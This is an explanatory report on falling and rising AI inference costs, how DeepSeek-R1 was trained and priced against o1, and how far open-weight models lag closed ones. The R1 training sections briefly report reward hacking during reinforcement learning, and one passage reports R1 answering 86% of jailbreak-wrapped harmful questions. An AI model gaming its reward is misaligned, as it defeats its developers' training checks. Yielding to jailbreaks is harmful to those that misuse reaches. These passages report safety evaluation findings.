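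Even without that problem, every interval includes zero, so the data are consistent with either a rise or a fall. The main weakness is the token counts, which Artificial Analysis measured only once, in July or August 2026. Zhu had to apply the same counts to all earlier months, so his series can't show whether a developer made a model less wordy after its release.

Zhu's first version, from August 2026, reported a result for the cost per task, but he withdrew it in the November revision. He now treats as established only that, at a given capability, the price per token fell faster than the prices of models already on sale. His estimates of that fall run from 29% to 59% a year, depending on how he treats measurement error and which benchmarks he trusts. This doesn't contradict the 13-fold fall that Emberson and Roodman found, because they follow the cheapest route to each score, and Zhu has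 costs per task for only 14 of the 87 models on that route.

### What the newest models cost to run

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best-scoring model at the time on each of their three benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. The range is wide because only five to seven models set a record on each benchmark. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

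Some of the apparent progress therefore comes from spending more. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved only about half as fast when the researchers held the cost of a run constant. Holding cost constant made much less difference on the other two benchmarks. They suggest this may be because scores in mathematics and coding benefited a lot from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts and doesn't directly make each answer more expensive.

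Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, disagrees with that last point. He thinks reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, so users have to pay for them to get the benefit. A developer can spread the cost of training over millions of users, but the cost of running the model recurs with every use. He therefore expects AI progress to become a lasting expense for users, and the growth in computing power behind recent progress to weaken.

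His numbers come from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. On the AIME, using a hundred times more computing power to answer questions raised the score from about 20% to 80%. Using a hundred times more computing power for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%, which is roughly half the gain. On a logarithmic scale, half the gain per step means twice as many steps, so developers would need 10,000 times (100 × 100) more training to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in reasoning.

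Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that costs can be high at first but disputes that they stay high. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost about three times as much, but the total cost fell to around a third in eight months, a rate of 5-fold a year. This is the opposite of the worked example above, because the token price rose while the total cost fell.

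Epoch AI estimates that the price of a fixed capability generally falls very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year. At the upper rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. According to the reply, the figure of 10,000 is also questionable, because OpenAI's charts have few points and no numbers on the horizontal axis, and because better training methods could change the slope. The reply's own argument has two caveats, which are that very small models may never make good agents and that models trained by distillation tend to do better on benchmarks than in unfamiliar situations.

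The reply is convincing for any fixed capability, and Ord's cost data can't contradict it because all the models in it were the best available at release. But customers see prices fall only if their needs stay the same, not if they keep moving to newer models. Suppose the cost of the newest capability rises 5-fold each year and every existing capability gets 5-fold cheaper. Three capabilities launched a year apart would cost $1, $5 and $25 per task at launch, and 20 cents, $1 and $5 a year after each launch. Someone who always waits a year pays much less than an early buyer, but their cost per task also rises 5-fold a year.

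Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that part of the rise comes from models taking on bigger jobs. A model that builds a whole program uses more tokens than one that fixes a line, just as a person would need more hours. A related Redwood Research analysis looked at tasks of the length that a model completes half the time. On these tasks, current frontier models cost roughly 3% of what a person would in wages, and that share hasn't grown as the tasks got longer. But bigger jobs can't explain the rise that Gundlach and colleagues found, because the record-setting models cost more per question on benchmarks whose questions stayed the same.

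Future costs at the frontier also depend on how much computing power is available. Epoch AI thinks a shortage is likely if current trends continue, especially for agents that process long histories. A shortage would make the best models more expensive, and most users would move to smaller models that were catching up quickly.

Claude Opus 5.5 has a list price 20% below that of Opus 5, but Anthropic says it costs 40% less to run. Both figures can be right if Opus 5.5 needs a quarter fewer tokens for the same work, since 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Anthropic also says it performs as well as Fable 5.1 on many tasks, according to Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*. These are a seller's claims, and the saving depends on the effort setting. Artificial Analysis found that Opus 5.5 cost about ten times as much per task at maximum effort as at low effort, so a customer who raises the effort setting can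 easily lose the 40% saving.

### Which cost to forecast

The cost of reaching a fixed score is the measure to use for estimating when a small clinic will be able to afford what the best model can do today. By the best estimates, it falls about 5-fold to 13-fold a year, and probably faster in the first months. What a software company will pay to keep its engineers on the newest model depends instead on the cost per task of whichever model is best at the time, which has been rising. List prices are a reasonable substitute for either measure only when the number of tokens per task stays about the same, and since o1 it often hasn't.

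Capability diffusion concerns the clinic's question, so a forecaster could have correctly expected frontier bills to rise and still have badly underestimated how fast capabilities spread. For the same reason, DeepSeek-R1 had to combine a low price per token with the ability to solve similar problems without using many times more tokens to be a cheap substitute for o1.

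## DeepSeek-R1: how it was made, what it cost and how close it came to o1

DeepSeek published R1's weights on 20 January 2025 along with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper on the model's training. OpenAI had published neither for o1. A peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), appeared in Nature that September, when the company gave its first figure for R1's training cost. Outsiders can therefore check R1's method, scores and cost in more detail than they usually can for a model near the frontier.

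### The base model and R1-Zero

DeepSeek built R1 from V3, a general language model it had released in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company first trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, which took just under two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. This stage produced a base model, which can continue almost any text but isn't yet good at following instructions.

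To make R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, the researchers gave this base model problems with answers that a program could check. For mathematics, the program compared the final answer with the known one. For code, it ran the model's solution against a set of tests. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, but not for the quality of the reasoning itself. The researchers decided against using another neural network as the judge because, in long training runs, models tend to find answers that score well with such a judge without being good, a problem called reward hacking.

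The training method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each question, the model writes 16 answers, and the software compares each answer's reward with those of the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and Aᵢ is its advantage. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If only one answer in 16 is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the question.

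The model therefore has to be able to solve some of the problems before training starts. Ege Erdil makes this point in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* and argues that most of the difficulty was getting a good, cheap and fast base model.

The full objective also limits how far one update can move the model:

J = average over the group of min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ) − β × D

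ρᵢ is the probability of answer i under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function removes any gain from pushing that ratio outside a set range. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, which the researchers replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

An older method, PPO, needs a second model of about the same size to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. That takes a lot of memory and computing power, and the reward is especially hard to predict for long reasoning, because the model may later discard what it has written so far. GRPO avoids the second model by comparing each answer's reward with the group's average. In DeepSeek's test on a small model, PPO did almost as well as GRPO, but only after careful tuning.

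Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. At this stage, the researchers had given it no worked examples of checking or correcting an answer.

But the base model had probably seen such examples. Its training text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages included answers from OpenAI's models. Whether the company also trained on such answers deliberately is disputed. It is also unclear how much the word "wait" reveals about what happens inside the model. Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the Nature paper, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand" on training, but he thought conclusions about the model's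 inner workings were premature.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning, was hard to read, and did poorly at writing and general questions. So the researchers went back to the base model and trained R1 in four stages:

1. They fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. These were correct answers from R1-Zero, which human annotators and V3 had rewritten.
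2. They repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. They collected about 600,000 correct reasoning answers from the resulting model, added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks, and fine-tuned the base model on all of them.
4. They applied reinforcement learning again, now on general requests as well. Other models scored the answers to those requests for helpfulness and safety. The researchers used the preference scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking.

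These stages made the model more useful but added little to its reasoning ability, most of which R1-Zero already had. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam, two points above R1-Zero, and scored four points below R1-Zero on GPQA Diamond. The gains were much larger on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers to everyday requests, where the score rose from 24.7% to 87.6%, and on Aider Polyglot, where it rose from 12.2% to 53.3%.

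The researchers also used the 800,000 examples from the third stage to fine-tune six smaller open-weight models, versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, against 63.6% for o1-mini, the smaller version of o1 that OpenAI released in September 2024. When the researchers instead applied reinforcement learning directly to a Qwen model of the same size, it scored only 47%.

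R1 is far too big for a home computer, but a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 16 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, which fits on a high-end consumer graphics card. These smaller models may have done more than R1 to spread the capability to individual users.

The smallest models are less impressive outside mathematics. The 1.5-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4o on the AIME by 28.9% to 9.3%, and DeepSeek's researchers describe it as outperforming the best closed models. But GPT-4o led by 49.9% to 33.8% on GPQA Diamond and scored nearly twice as high on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench.

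### R1 and o1 on the same tests

*DeepSeek-R1* gives scores for both models on ten benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| DROP | Reasoning about a text | 92.2 | 90.2 |
| SimpleQA | Little-known facts | 30.1 | 47.0 |
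| LiveCodeBench | Coding problems | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Codeforces | Programming contests (percentile among people) | 96.3 | 96.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real bugs | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 53.3 | 61.7 |

R1 and o1 each lead on five benchmarks, but R1's largest lead is 2.5 points, while o1 leads by 17 points on SimpleQA, 8 on Aider Polyglot and 4 on GPQA Diamond. Several of the other differences are too small to mean anything. For example, the 2024 AIME has 30 questions, so R1's 0.6-point lead there amounts to about a fifth of a question. DeepSeek had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China, so it took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, and the two companies may not have tested under the same conditions.

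Companies also choose which scores to publish, so Erdil expected o1 to be somewhat better than R1 overall, though he thought the two were comparable for most uses.

Questions written after R1's training are a better test, because R1 cannot have seen them. On the 2025 AIME, R1 solved 75% and o1 80%, a difference of less than one question in 15. DeepSeek ran this test itself but had no control over the questions. R1 also fell slightly short of o1 on WeirdML, the independent benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. Developers are unlikely to have trained their models for such tasks, so this result is good evidence that R1 had not fully caught up.

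On 24 January 2025, R1 shared first place with o1 and an experimental Gemini model in the version of Arena's voter-based ranking that corrects for length and formatting. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs*, published the day after the release, called R1 a true replication of o1. That seems right for competition mathematics and programming contests, but o1 was still ahead in factual knowledge, code editing and unfamiliar problems.

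R1 was much easier to misuse than o1. DeepSeek's researchers combined harmful questions with 2,232 jailbreak prompts, instructions meant to get around a model's safety training. R1 gave unsafe answers 86% of the time, against 12% for o1. A filter on DeepSeek's own service cut R1's rate to 4%, but anyone can download the weights and run R1 without the filter.

### A lag of one month or four

How far R1 was behind depends on which version of o1 you start from:

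| Starting point | Date | Days until R1 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 130 |
| Full o1, in ChatGPT | 5 December 2024 | 46 |
| The o1 version in DeepSeek's comparison | 17 December 2024 | 34 |

The 17 December version of o1 was an update to an existing product, and DeepSeek must have been well into its own work by then, since the V3 report from the same month mentions that V3 had learned from a model in the R1 series. People who want to stress how fast DeepSeek was tend to count from a late date like this one. In *DeepSeek R1*, for example, Lockwood lists the gap of only one month among the reasons the model mattered.

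130 days is the better figure for how long it takes to copy a new kind of model, because competitors learned from o1-preview that long reasoning worked. The lag at a given level of performance depends on the benchmark. V3 beat o1-preview on MATH-500 in December, so the lag at that score was under four months. The lag behind the full o1 was about six weeks on the tests where R1 matched it, and longer on the others.

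All of these figures also depend on when companies choose to publish. OpenAI had o1-preview before its September release, and DeepSeek had some version of R1 before its January release, so nobody outside the companies can tell how far apart their research was.

Comparing the base models gives a longer lag. Erdil estimated that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American companies in training efficiency. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared V3 with American models seven to ten months older. R1 was much closer to o1 than V3 was to the best American base models of its time, probably because companies had only just started training models to reason.

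### What the training cost

The best-known figure for DeepSeek's costs, $5.6 million, is for V3. The company multiplied the hours its chips had run by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, and it later did the same for R1:

| Training stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: handling longer inputs | 119,000 | $238,000 |
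| V3: later training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: making the supervised examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The R1 stages add up to $294,000, or 5% of the total. This is the cost of turning V3's base model into R1, and anyone who starts without a base model has to pay for that first. When DeepSeek published the figure in September 2025, some reports gave it as the cost of the whole model, as in the CTV News headline *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*.

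Some commentators suspected that training V3 had cost more than the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported. Erdil checked the figure using the standard rule that training takes about six calculations per active parameter per token. For V3, that gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations. DeepSeek's chips could have done more than four times as many in the time they ran. Erdil concluded that the cost was, if anything, high for a model of this design, probably because its experts are on different chips and have to exchange a lot of data. The check assumes that DeepSeek gave the right number of training tokens, which outsiders can't verify.

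Erdil also estimated that R1's added training cost about $1 million, months before DeepSeek published the cost. His estimate was more than three times the published figure, but still low enough to show that this training was cheap. He had assumed about 65,000 answers per training step, but the real number was 512, so DeepSeek must have used its chips much less efficiently in this phase than he thought.

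The published figures leave out most of the cost of being able to train such a model. The V3 report's figure excludes earlier research and test runs, the R1 table excludes experiments with a smaller model on other chips, and neither includes salaries. The rental price covers the chips only for the time these runs took, but a company also needs chips for failed and exploratory runs. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* repeats reports, which Amodei could not confirm, that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of this generation, worth roughly $1 billion. If so, the cluster that trained V3 was about 4% of them.

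The popular contrast between DeepSeek's $6 million and the billions that American companies spend compares the cost of one training run with whole company budgets. Amodei put the training cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best American models at the time, at a few tens of millions of dollars. On that basis, V3 cost between a tenth and a quarter as much to train.

The relevant cost depends on how a company tries to catch up. A company that wants to do what DeepSeek did has to pay for research staff, chips and failed runs, while one that downloads V3's base model and follows the R1 paper needs a few hundred thousand dollars of computing time and people who can make the training work.

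### What R1 cost to use

DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens for R1, and OpenAI charged $60 for o1, about 27 times as much. Based on DeepSeek's figures, it is very unlikely that R1 used enough extra tokens to cancel out this difference. On problems from 93 mathematics competitions held in 2024, R1 used an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens per attempt and solved 61.8%. At R1's price, that is 1.9 cents per attempt, or about 3 cents per solved problem.

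At $60 per million output tokens, o1 would have had to use only about 320 tokens per attempt to match R1's cost of 1.9 cents. GPT-4o, which answers without long reasoning, used 711 tokens per attempt on the same problems and solved only 24.7% of them. At its launch price of $15 per million output tokens, GPT-4o cost about 4 cents per solved problem. R1 was therefore far cheaper per task than o1 and roughly as cheap as GPT-4o.

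Erdil attributed most of the price difference to profit margins. He thought OpenAI charged far more than o1 cost to run, while DeepSeek sold R1 close to cost. He couldn't rule out that R1 was also more efficient. DeepSeek's prices for V3 suggest that it wasn't selling R1 at a large loss, since V3 has the same architecture and size as R1, and the regular price for V3's output was only $1.10.

If Erdil is right, the price of o1-level performance fell so fast mainly because OpenAI's monopoly on it ended. The price of GPT-4o-level performance had already fallen about as much in 2024.

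### The market fall of 27 January

Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January 2025, a week after the release. The company lost almost $600 billion in market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day. Other technology shares fell too, as investors worried that cheaper models would threaten the leading AI companies and their suppliers.

The timing suggests that few investors had followed the technical news. V3's training cost had been public since December, and R1's scores and price for a week. Hardly anything new about the model came out on the 27th. Public attention had grown in the meantime, and Amodei attributed this partly to R1 showing users its full chain of reasoning, while o1 showed only the final answer. Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* also noted that people found the reasoning fascinating and sometimes got more out of it than out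 of the answer.

A share price can fall this much without investors having been sure of anything, so the size of the fall doesn't show how wrong their expectations were. Suppose investors think cheap AI would halve Nvidia's value, and R1 makes them raise the probability of cheap AI from 10% to 40%. The shares should then fall from 95% to 80% of what they would be worth without cheap AI, a drop of about 16%.

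The fall also reflected expectations of demand for chips, a separate question from how soon an open-weight model would match o1. An investor could have predicted R1's release to the week and still sold Nvidia shares for fear that others would sell. Amodei found the fall "baffling" because he expected companies to spend any savings on training better models. The market reaction is good evidence that R1 surprised many people with money at stake, but it can't show what they had expected about the lag or prices. Measuring those expectations requires forecasts on both questions from before the release, including the crowd forecast that R1 settled.

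### Whether R1 was on trend

Amodei argued that DeepSeek's low costs were roughly what one should have expected. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about 4-fold a year. V3 came out somewhat less than a year after Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so an equally good model should have been three to four times cheaper to train. He thought V3 was worse than Sonnet by enough to account for another factor of two, so a training cost eight times lower than Sonnet's would be normal.

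V3 cost $5.6 million to train, and eight times that is about $45 million. If Sonnet cost less than $45 million to train, V3 was more expensive than the trend predicted. Amodei, who knew what Sonnet cost, concluded that V3 was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

Amodei's argument depends a lot on the factor of two, which was his own judgement. Without it, V3 would have been ahead of the trend if Sonnet had cost more than about $22 million, and "a few tens of millions" could easily be more than that. Amodei also had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement, since he runs a rival company and was arguing in the same essay for stricter controls on chip exports to China. But Erdil, who had no such stake, also found V3's cost plausible for its design, pointing out that DeepSeek had developed most of the ingredients step by step during 2024 and had published some of them months before.

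Amodei found R1 less interesting than V3. He argued that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought large gains, so any company with a strong base model could produce something like o1. He expected this to end quickly as the leading companies spent hundreds of millions of dollars or more on reinforcement learning. How far other companies have lagged behind the leaders since R1 is a test of that prediction.

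Others saw R1 as a break because it undercut the assumption, which Atalan had described, that the United States had a decisive lead. A Chinese company with a fairly small team had come close to OpenAI's best public model within months and released the result for free. Amodei partly agreed. He called V3 an expected point on the cost curve, but a Chinese company had reached that point first. This had never happened before, and he considered it geopolitically significant.

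The two readings therefore conflict less than they seem to. The trend explains why a model of V3's quality could cost $5.6 million at the end of 2024, and margins explain most of R1's low price. Neither explains why a Chinese company got there first or why it released the weights. People who had followed the cost data could have expected a model like R1 but still been wrong about who would make it and whether anyone could download it.

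R1-Zero is harder to explain as part of the cost trend. In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a commenter quoted the team behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, who considered R1-Zero significantly more important than R1. The commenter asked whether the big companies had already known that a model could learn to reason without human examples, or whether Amodei was leaving this out of his essay on purpose. Outsiders can't tell what the companies knew, but the method was not public at this scale until January 2025, after which anyone could read how to do it. Trends in training costs don't capture that change.

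### How much people used it

In August 2026, four analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). They contrasted it with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, open-weight models from 2026 that can do many of the coding and agent tasks from which Anthropic earns its money.

"Nobody" is an exaggeration, as the firm's own earlier data suggest. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debrief 128 Days Later* reported that use of R1 and V3 through other companies' servers had grown almost 20-fold since R1's release, while DeepSeek's own service lost share. Developers were paying for at least some of that use. But the growth started from a very low level, and the number of tokens is a poor measure of how valuable the work was.

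DeepSeek's own list of R1's weaknesses supports the later judgement. R1 could not use tools such as a search engine or a calculator, which an agent needs. DeepSeek had also done little reinforcement learning on software engineering, because the tests took too long to run, and R1 was not much better than V3 at it. R1 had matched o1 mainly on self-contained problems with short, checkable answers, and few businesses pay to have such problems solved.

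The AI researcher Huan Sun said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) that almost all work that year on reinforcement learning in language models might have been inspired by R1 in some way.

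## How far open-weight models trail the best closed ones

R1 was six weeks to four months behind o1, depending on the version of o1 and the test. To judge whether that was unusually fast, you need the lags of many open-weight models, and researchers have published several sets of them since 2024. Their estimates for 2026 mostly fall between three and ten months, and much of the disagreement comes from how they measure the lag.

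### Starting and stopping the clock

A lag is like a clock that starts when the first closed model reaches a score and stops when the first open-weight model does. Suppose a benchmark has the following record, with every release on the first of the month, and you do the sums on 1 December:

| Score | First closed model | First open-weight model | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | January | May | 4 months |
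| 50 | March | August | 5 months |
| 60 | June | None yet | 6 months and running |
| 70 | October | None yet | 2 months and running |

The two completed lags average 4.5 months. The lag at 60 has already reached six months and is still growing, so it will be longer than either completed lag, and leaving it out makes open-weight models look faster than they are. Including the unfinished lags at their current lengths lowers the average further, to 4.25 months, because the lag at 70 has only just begun. Medical researchers have the same problem when they estimate survival times and some patients are still alive at the end of a trial.

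One way around this is to measure the lag as the time since the best closed model was last no better than today's best open-weight model. On 1 December the best open-weight model scores 50, and the closed frontier passed 50 in June, so the lag is six months. On 1 November it was five. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so levels that nobody has matched yet affect it. In this example it starts at two months in May, climbs to five, drops back to two in August and then climbs to six. It averages 3.8 months over the whole period, compared with 4.5 for the finished clocks from the same record.

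The two figures describe only gaps that have closed or the age of today's gap, so a forecaster still has to estimate when an open-weight model will reach 70.

The measured lag can also be wrong because no benchmark tests every model. If the first open-weight model that could have reached a score was never tested, the measured lag is too long. A model's score also varies a little from run to run, so the first model to reach a given score often does so partly by luck. Most benchmarks test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to reach a score early by luck.

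The gap in points between open-weight and closed models can change while the lag in time stays the same. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November 2026, it scored 46 on the Intelligence Index, 12 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. By mid-November Anthropic had released Fable 5.2, which scored 65, and the gap had grown to 19 points. The lag at a score of 46 did not change, because it is the time between the first closed model reaching that score and Kimi K3.1 Pro reaching it.

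The gap in points between open-weight and closed models is roughly the lag multiplied by the speed of progress. On Epoch AI's test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly, which uses 60 photos from three builds, scores rose from 28% to 80% in the ten months to September 2026. Open-weight models were about seven months behind. If progress was steady, at about 5 points a month, that lag means a gap of about 36 points. On a test where scores rise by one point a month, the same lag would mean a gap of only 7 points.

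### Epoch AI's estimates from 2024 to 2026

Epoch AI has published three estimates of the average lag:

| Published | What it compares | Average lag | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Individual benchmarks | About a year | Varies by benchmark |
| October 2025 | ECI, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) | 7 (0 to 14) |
| May 2026 | ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months | 8 (7 to 11) |

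Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-5 scores 150, and the original GPT-4 scores about 126.

In the table, the delay for open-weight models falls by two-thirds within a year or so, partly because they caught up and partly because the method of measuring it changed. For the 2024 report, researchers measured the lag on each benchmark separately, and Epoch AI gives lags from 6 months on GPQA Diamond to 20 months on MMLU. The report's lead researcher, Ben Cottier, summarized this for TIME as "a lag of about one year". The best-known example was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model released in July 2024, which matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4's release.

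In the October 2025 analysis, Epoch AI used the ECI and treated two models as equal if the difference in their scores was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V2, with a score of 125, therefore counts as having caught up with GPT-4, with 126, after about 14 months. That lag is nearly as long as the one found with the old method. But the analysis also rates Llama 3.1 405B as equal to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model in July 2024, which was released only a month before the Llama model. Llama 3.1 405B can therefore be a valid example of a 16-month lag or a one-month lag, depending on which closed model it is compared with.

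This was possible because the best closed models hardly improved for more than a year after GPT-4. Cloutier and colleagues point out that OpenAI designed GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4, not smarter. Open-weight developers took a long time to match GPT-4, but when they did, the best closed models were not far ahead. An average over the whole range of scores includes both that long lag and the short lags of mid-2024.

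The real part of the change is clearest around R1's release. Just before it, the best downloadable model on MATH Level 5 was Phi-4, which trailed o1 by 29 percentage points. R1 trailed o3-mini, the best closed model in early February 2025, by 2 points.

A forecaster who applied the 2024 estimate of a one-year lag would have expected an open-weight model to match o1-preview around September 2025. R1 came eight months earlier. But the estimate was an average, with lags of 6 months on one benchmark and 20 on another, so forecasters had good reason to treat it as uncertain.

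In May 2026, Epoch AI described the gap as slightly larger than in October, at 4 months instead of 3.5. That difference is too small to show that the gap grew. The interval around the earlier figure easily includes the later one, the earlier figure covers almost three years and the later one five months, and the researchers had changed the method again. In October they measured the time between the closed and the open-weight curve at each score both had reached, which leaves out the levels that open-weight models had not matched yet. In May they measured the gap day by day, as in the second method above.

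The four-month estimate also depends on a generous rule for ties. The researchers randomly resample the benchmark results many times and recompute the index each time. They count an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. If they instead require it to have a higher score, the average lag grows from four months to six.

Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, shows how lenient the rule is. It scores 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 by 18 November 2025, so by score alone Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release. But its uncertainty range runs from 148 to 159, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 151 to 161, so many random draws will put Kimi K2.6 ahead. The rule also favours models that have taken few tests, because their wider ranges make them count as level sooner.

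The best closed score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 159.4 with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. At that pace, the 8-point gap between open and closed models corresponds to a little over seven months. For a general index, six months is therefore probably a fairer summary of the lag in early 2026 than four.

Missing scores, however, can make the gap look larger than it is. In October 2025, Epoch AI had too few results to place OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2 on the index, although both were probably better than the best open-weight model it had scored. In May 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about a month old and still had no score.

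### Public and hidden questions

Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are unpublished, plausibly because the models' developers optimize more for public benchmarks.

A May 2026 comparison of open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks used about 110 crossings of score thresholds, mostly spaced 5 percentage points apart. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the nine benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones, which include FrontierMath, WeirdML and the research group METR's tasks for measuring how long a job a model can complete. If the private benchmarks are right, the lag is almost twice as long as the public ones suggest.

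The data behind the factor of two are rough. For each crossing, the analysts had to decide whether some untested model had probably been first, and they left most of those decisions to an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7. They overruled it only to include more data. The private benchmarks also differ from the public ones in what they test. All three benchmarks that the analysts class as reasoning tests are private, so some of the gap could come from the subject rather than the secrecy. The private benchmarks also aren't all fully private. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath problems, and testing a closed model on the ARC-AGI puzzles means sending the puzzles to its developer. Both would help closed models and make the lag look longer than it is.

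Another objection is that open-weight models may score too low on private benchmarks in particular, because of how testers run them. To keep their questions secret, testers avoid the Chinese developers' own services and use outside hosts that promise not to keep any data. These hosts sometimes run a model slightly wrong, through a bug or a poor setting, and the loss in quality is hard to notice.

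If the longer lag arises because developers train towards public tests, it is closer to what users will find in their own work, since no developer has trained on those exact tasks. The lag there could even exceed ten months, because developers also train on the general kind of task that private benchmarks contain, but nobody has measured this. If poor hosting explains the longer lag, the weights can perform better than their private scores indicate, but customers who buy from those hosts still get the worse version.

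A US government test separates the two explanations to some extent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own servers and checked the set-up by reproducing some of Z.ai's published scores. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes a public programming benchmark and PortBench, a non-public one that CAISI wrote itself, in which a model has to translate a program into another programming language:

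| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (non-public) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

Percentage scores bunch together near 100%, so comparing odds (the score divided by its shortfall from 100%) is fairer. GPT-5.5's odds are 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public test and 5 times on the non-public one. For Mythos Preview, the ratio rises from 2.8 to 5.6, and for Opus 4.8 it is 2.2 on both. GLM-5.2 therefore looks worse on the non-public test relative to two of the three closed models, and careless hosting can't be the reason. However, this is only one pair of benchmarks, and GPT-5.5's low score on the public test explains some of the difference.

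Cloutier and colleagues make the same observation less formally. On their set of agent benchmarks, the open-weight Kimi K3 may score higher than Anthropic's Fable 5. They still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it.

### The same model on different tests

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and enough people tested it that we can compare the same model's results across different tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared it with older closed models on computer security in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The tests were 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill, and a few long exercises in simulated networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the Intelligence Index instead, and identifies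 when a closed model first reached each open-weight model's score.

| Source | Test | Closed model of about the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Coding benchmarks | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months at most |
| yaroslavvb | Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Short security tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
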